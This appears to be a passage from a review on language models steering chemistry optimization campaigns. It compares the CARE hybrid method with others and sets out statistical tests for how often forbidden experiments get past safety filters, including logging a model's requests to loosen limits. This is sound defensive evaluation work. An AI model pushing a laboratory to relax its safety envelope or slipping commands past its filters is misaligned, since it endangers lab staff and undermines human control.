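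In molecular design, the model writes each molecule freely instead of picking from a list as it does when choosing reaction conditions. A safety test of whether a molecule is in the allowed set would therefore need a rule that can judge molecules nobody anticipated. The scoring programs don't provide such a rule, because a molecule could score well for resembling a drug even if it were explosive or impossible to make.

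### A language model that writes the ranking

*CARE* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that gives the language model less direct control. The model writes a short program that scores every untested condition. Separately, a numerical method without a language model combines several conventional rankings to pick a default experiment. A fixed rule, called a gate, then compares the default with the program's candidate and chooses the latter only if it also has enough numerical support.

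The group replayed eight sets of reaction data, with 30 repetitions each. Each search began with five known results and allowed ten more experiments. CARE had a lower average regret than all six competing methods on all eight tasks. The table gives the final regret for four of these tasks, as a percentage of the range between the worst and best results in the dataset.

| Task | CARE | Numerical method alone | Model's program alone |
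|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling (simulated yields) | 1% | 10% | 23% |
| Amide coupling | 8% | 16% | 19% |
| Buchwald–Hartwig coupling A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Direct arylation | 8% | 21% | 15% |

On the first two tasks, the language model's program alone did worse than the numerical method, but the combination did better than either. The gate used the model's candidate in only 52 of 300 decisions for the Suzuki coupling and 36 of 300 for the amide coupling. Removing the gate and accepting every eligible candidate from the model raised the final regret on the amide coupling from 8% to 12%. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash made little difference on the two tasks tested. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from how CARE combines the two rankings.

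The membership proof covers every experiment CARE chooses, because both candidates come from the same fixed list. Before using a program, the software checks that it gives every remaining condition a finite score, which also catches the "not a number" error described earlier. The software also runs the program with restricted permissions. Without these restrictions, a faulty or malicious program might change the list.

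These checks do not assess the chemistry. Liu and colleagues state that their replays do not model safety or reagent availability, and that a valid program does not replace laboratory judgement. The gate does not test for danger either, since the numerical support it checks for is evidence of a high yield.

### What is the optimizer still for?

In the simulated hydrogen experiments, o3 alone did slightly better than o3 with an optimizer. MacKnight's group paid about $0.16 for a campaign of 20 suggestions with o3 and $2.14 with Claude Opus 4, far less than most campaigns spend on chemicals. A laboratory could reasonably question whether it still needs the optimizer. The optimizer still offers calibrated uncertainty, systematic search and a guarantee that every suggestion belongs to the allowed set, though some of these are easier to replace than others.

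Uncertainty matters most when measurements conflict. Suppose three runs at condition A yield 90%, 45% and 45%, and three runs at condition B yield 70%, 68% and 72%. A has the best single result, but B has a higher average and varies much less. A Gaussian process that allows for measurement noise uses all six runs, whereas the Chan–Lam results suggest that a language model may overweight the 90% result. The same bias would be dangerous with temperatures. If three identical runs peaked at 70, 72 and 110 °C, a model that focused on the most favourable result would overlook the 110 °C peak, which matters most for safety.

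Systematic search helps when the language model's assumptions are wrong. Cissé and colleagues gave their hybrid mostly helpful hints, but one mistakenly recommended more than 4 milligrams of catalyst when the optimum was exactly 4. The language model mostly stayed above 4 milligrams. In one run, the optimizer tested outside the recommended range and found the best mixture itself. In another, one of the optimizer's experiments led the model to change course and find the optimum. A third run ended slightly short of the best rate, so this doesn't always work. Gupta, Hartford and Liu's agents performed equally well when the experimental results were shuffled, so they would have needed an optimizer that responds to data even more.

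Of the optimizer's advantages, enforced membership bears most directly on safety and is also the easiest to provide without an optimizer. The filter that kept random search within the limits in Hickman's tests would work just as well for a language model that chooses alone. But a laboratory that removes the optimizer may accidentally remove the filter too, because in many programs the two are the same code. MacKnight's language models had no optimizer to confine them to the list, and function calling alone was not enough to do it.

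### Why these benchmarks cannot show a hazard

A lookup table contains only experiments that chemists have carried out, and they will usually have left out combinations they considered dangerous. For each experiment, the table records a yield or conversion but not the heat, gas or pressure produced. Testing a method on the table therefore doesn't show whether the experiments it chooses would be safe in another laboratory.

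Hazards are also harder to notice at small scale. One of MacKnight's Suzuki datasets comes from a platform that screened reactions in nanomole amounts. If a reaction releases 200 kilojoules per mole, a nanomole releases 0.2 millijoules, which is too little to notice, while a full mole releases enough heat to warm a litre of water by almost 50 °C. The lookup table would show the same yield at both scales.

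If a model suggests something outside the table, the program records a missing value. A misspelled solvent and a mixture that would explode each use one turn. Such a test can count these suggestions but cannot measure how dangerous they are.

Simulated yields have the same limitation. Neither the hydrogen simulator nor the one used for Sara's results calculates heat, so a method that goes directly to a dangerous region scores well if the predicted yield there is high.

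Real laboratory campaigns can reveal hazards, but they are usually short. If a campaign of 15 independent experiments has no incidents, the true incident rate could still be as high as 18% per experiment at 95% confidence. Nobody would run a dangerous reactor hundreds of times to get a better estimate, so researchers need a way to count leaks without creating real hazards.

### How to measure leaks

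To test whether forbidden commands get past the checks, a laboratory could connect its own control software to a simulated reactor, or to real instruments that contain only water. The language model would work as usual, but a forbidden command would do no harm. The testers would need to record the model's proposals separately from the commands the laboratory runs, because a low count of forbidden commands run could mean either that the model proposed few or that the checks blocked most of them.

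| Record | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The model's original text | How often the model proposes forbidden conditions |
| The values after conversion | How often parsing, units, names or rounding change an experiment |
| The commands sent to the instruments | How often a forbidden experiment gets through |
| Requests to change the limits, and their outcomes | How often the model tries to loosen the envelope, and how often it succeeds |

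The testers should also place forbidden regions where a model could get a higher yield by breaking a limit. The Suzuki reaction from the running example already has such a region, because its highest yield is at a pressure below the approved minimum. Other regions could test rules that link two variables, such as a different maximum temperature for each solvent.

To measure hazards that the constraints don't cover, testers could mark some conditions inside the search space as dangerous, such as every condition that contains water in a Grignard reaction, without telling the model or the software. They would then count how many marked conditions the hybrid runs, compared with the optimizer alone and with random choice. If the hybrid runs more of them, the language model is steering the search toward dangerous conditions, even if it never leaves the search space.

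The prompts also need to vary, since Cissé's group found that GPT-5 followed one instruction every time and another only half the time. Some prompts should state the limits clearly, and others should omit them or give them in unfamiliar units. An attached paper could recommend 110 °C when the limit is 80 °C, or a user could press for a higher yield. Hu's results suggest using unpublished test problems, because a model that recognizes a problem may behave differently from one that has to explore.

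Even a perfect result would need careful interpretation. Suppose a model makes 400 suggestions and the laboratory runs no forbidden experiment. If every run had the same independent probability p of a leak, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. The largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0075.

The true leak rate could therefore be as high as about 0.75% per run at 95% confidence. At that rate, a campaign of 100 runs would have about a 53% chance of at least one leak. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 clean runs.

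Runs from the same campaign are not independent, which makes the result weaker still. MacKnight's 400 suggestions per model and dataset, for example, came from 20 campaigns of 20. Within a campaign, each suggestion depends on the same prompt and on earlier results, so a model that misreads a unit once may misread it every time. A common correction replaces the number of runs N with an effective number,

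N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per campaign and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, 400 runs are worth about 138 independent ones, and the upper limit on the leak rate rises from 0.75% to 2.1%. If the runs in each campaign are perfectly correlated, the test is worth only 20 runs and the limit is 14%. The testers could not estimate ρ from a clean result either, because data with no leaks cannot show whether leaks tend to occur together.

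Counting campaigns is safer than counting runs, because runs within a campaign may be correlated. If 20 independent campaigns produce no leak, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such campaigns that would contain one is about 14%. Many short campaigns with different prompts are therefore more informative than a few long ones. Some long campaigns are still necessary, because a model may stop applying a limit or apply it differently only after many rounds.

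Testing the filter separately can give a much tighter estimate of the leak rate. Suppose the model makes four forbidden proposals in 400 independent ones. This implies a forbidden-proposal rate of at most 2.3%, but it tests the filter only four times. The testers could also send 1,000 forbidden points directly to the filter. If it stops them all, its failure rate is below about 0.3%. Multiplying the two limits gives a leak rate of at most 0.007% per run, with at least 90% confidence.

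That calculation assumes the filter stops the model's forbidden proposals as reliably as it stops the testers' own. It may not, because people tend to test for mistakes they have already thought of. The 1,000 points should therefore include forbidden proposals that language models made in earlier tests, in their original wording, so that the parser and name-matching software are tested on the same kinds of errors as in a real campaign.
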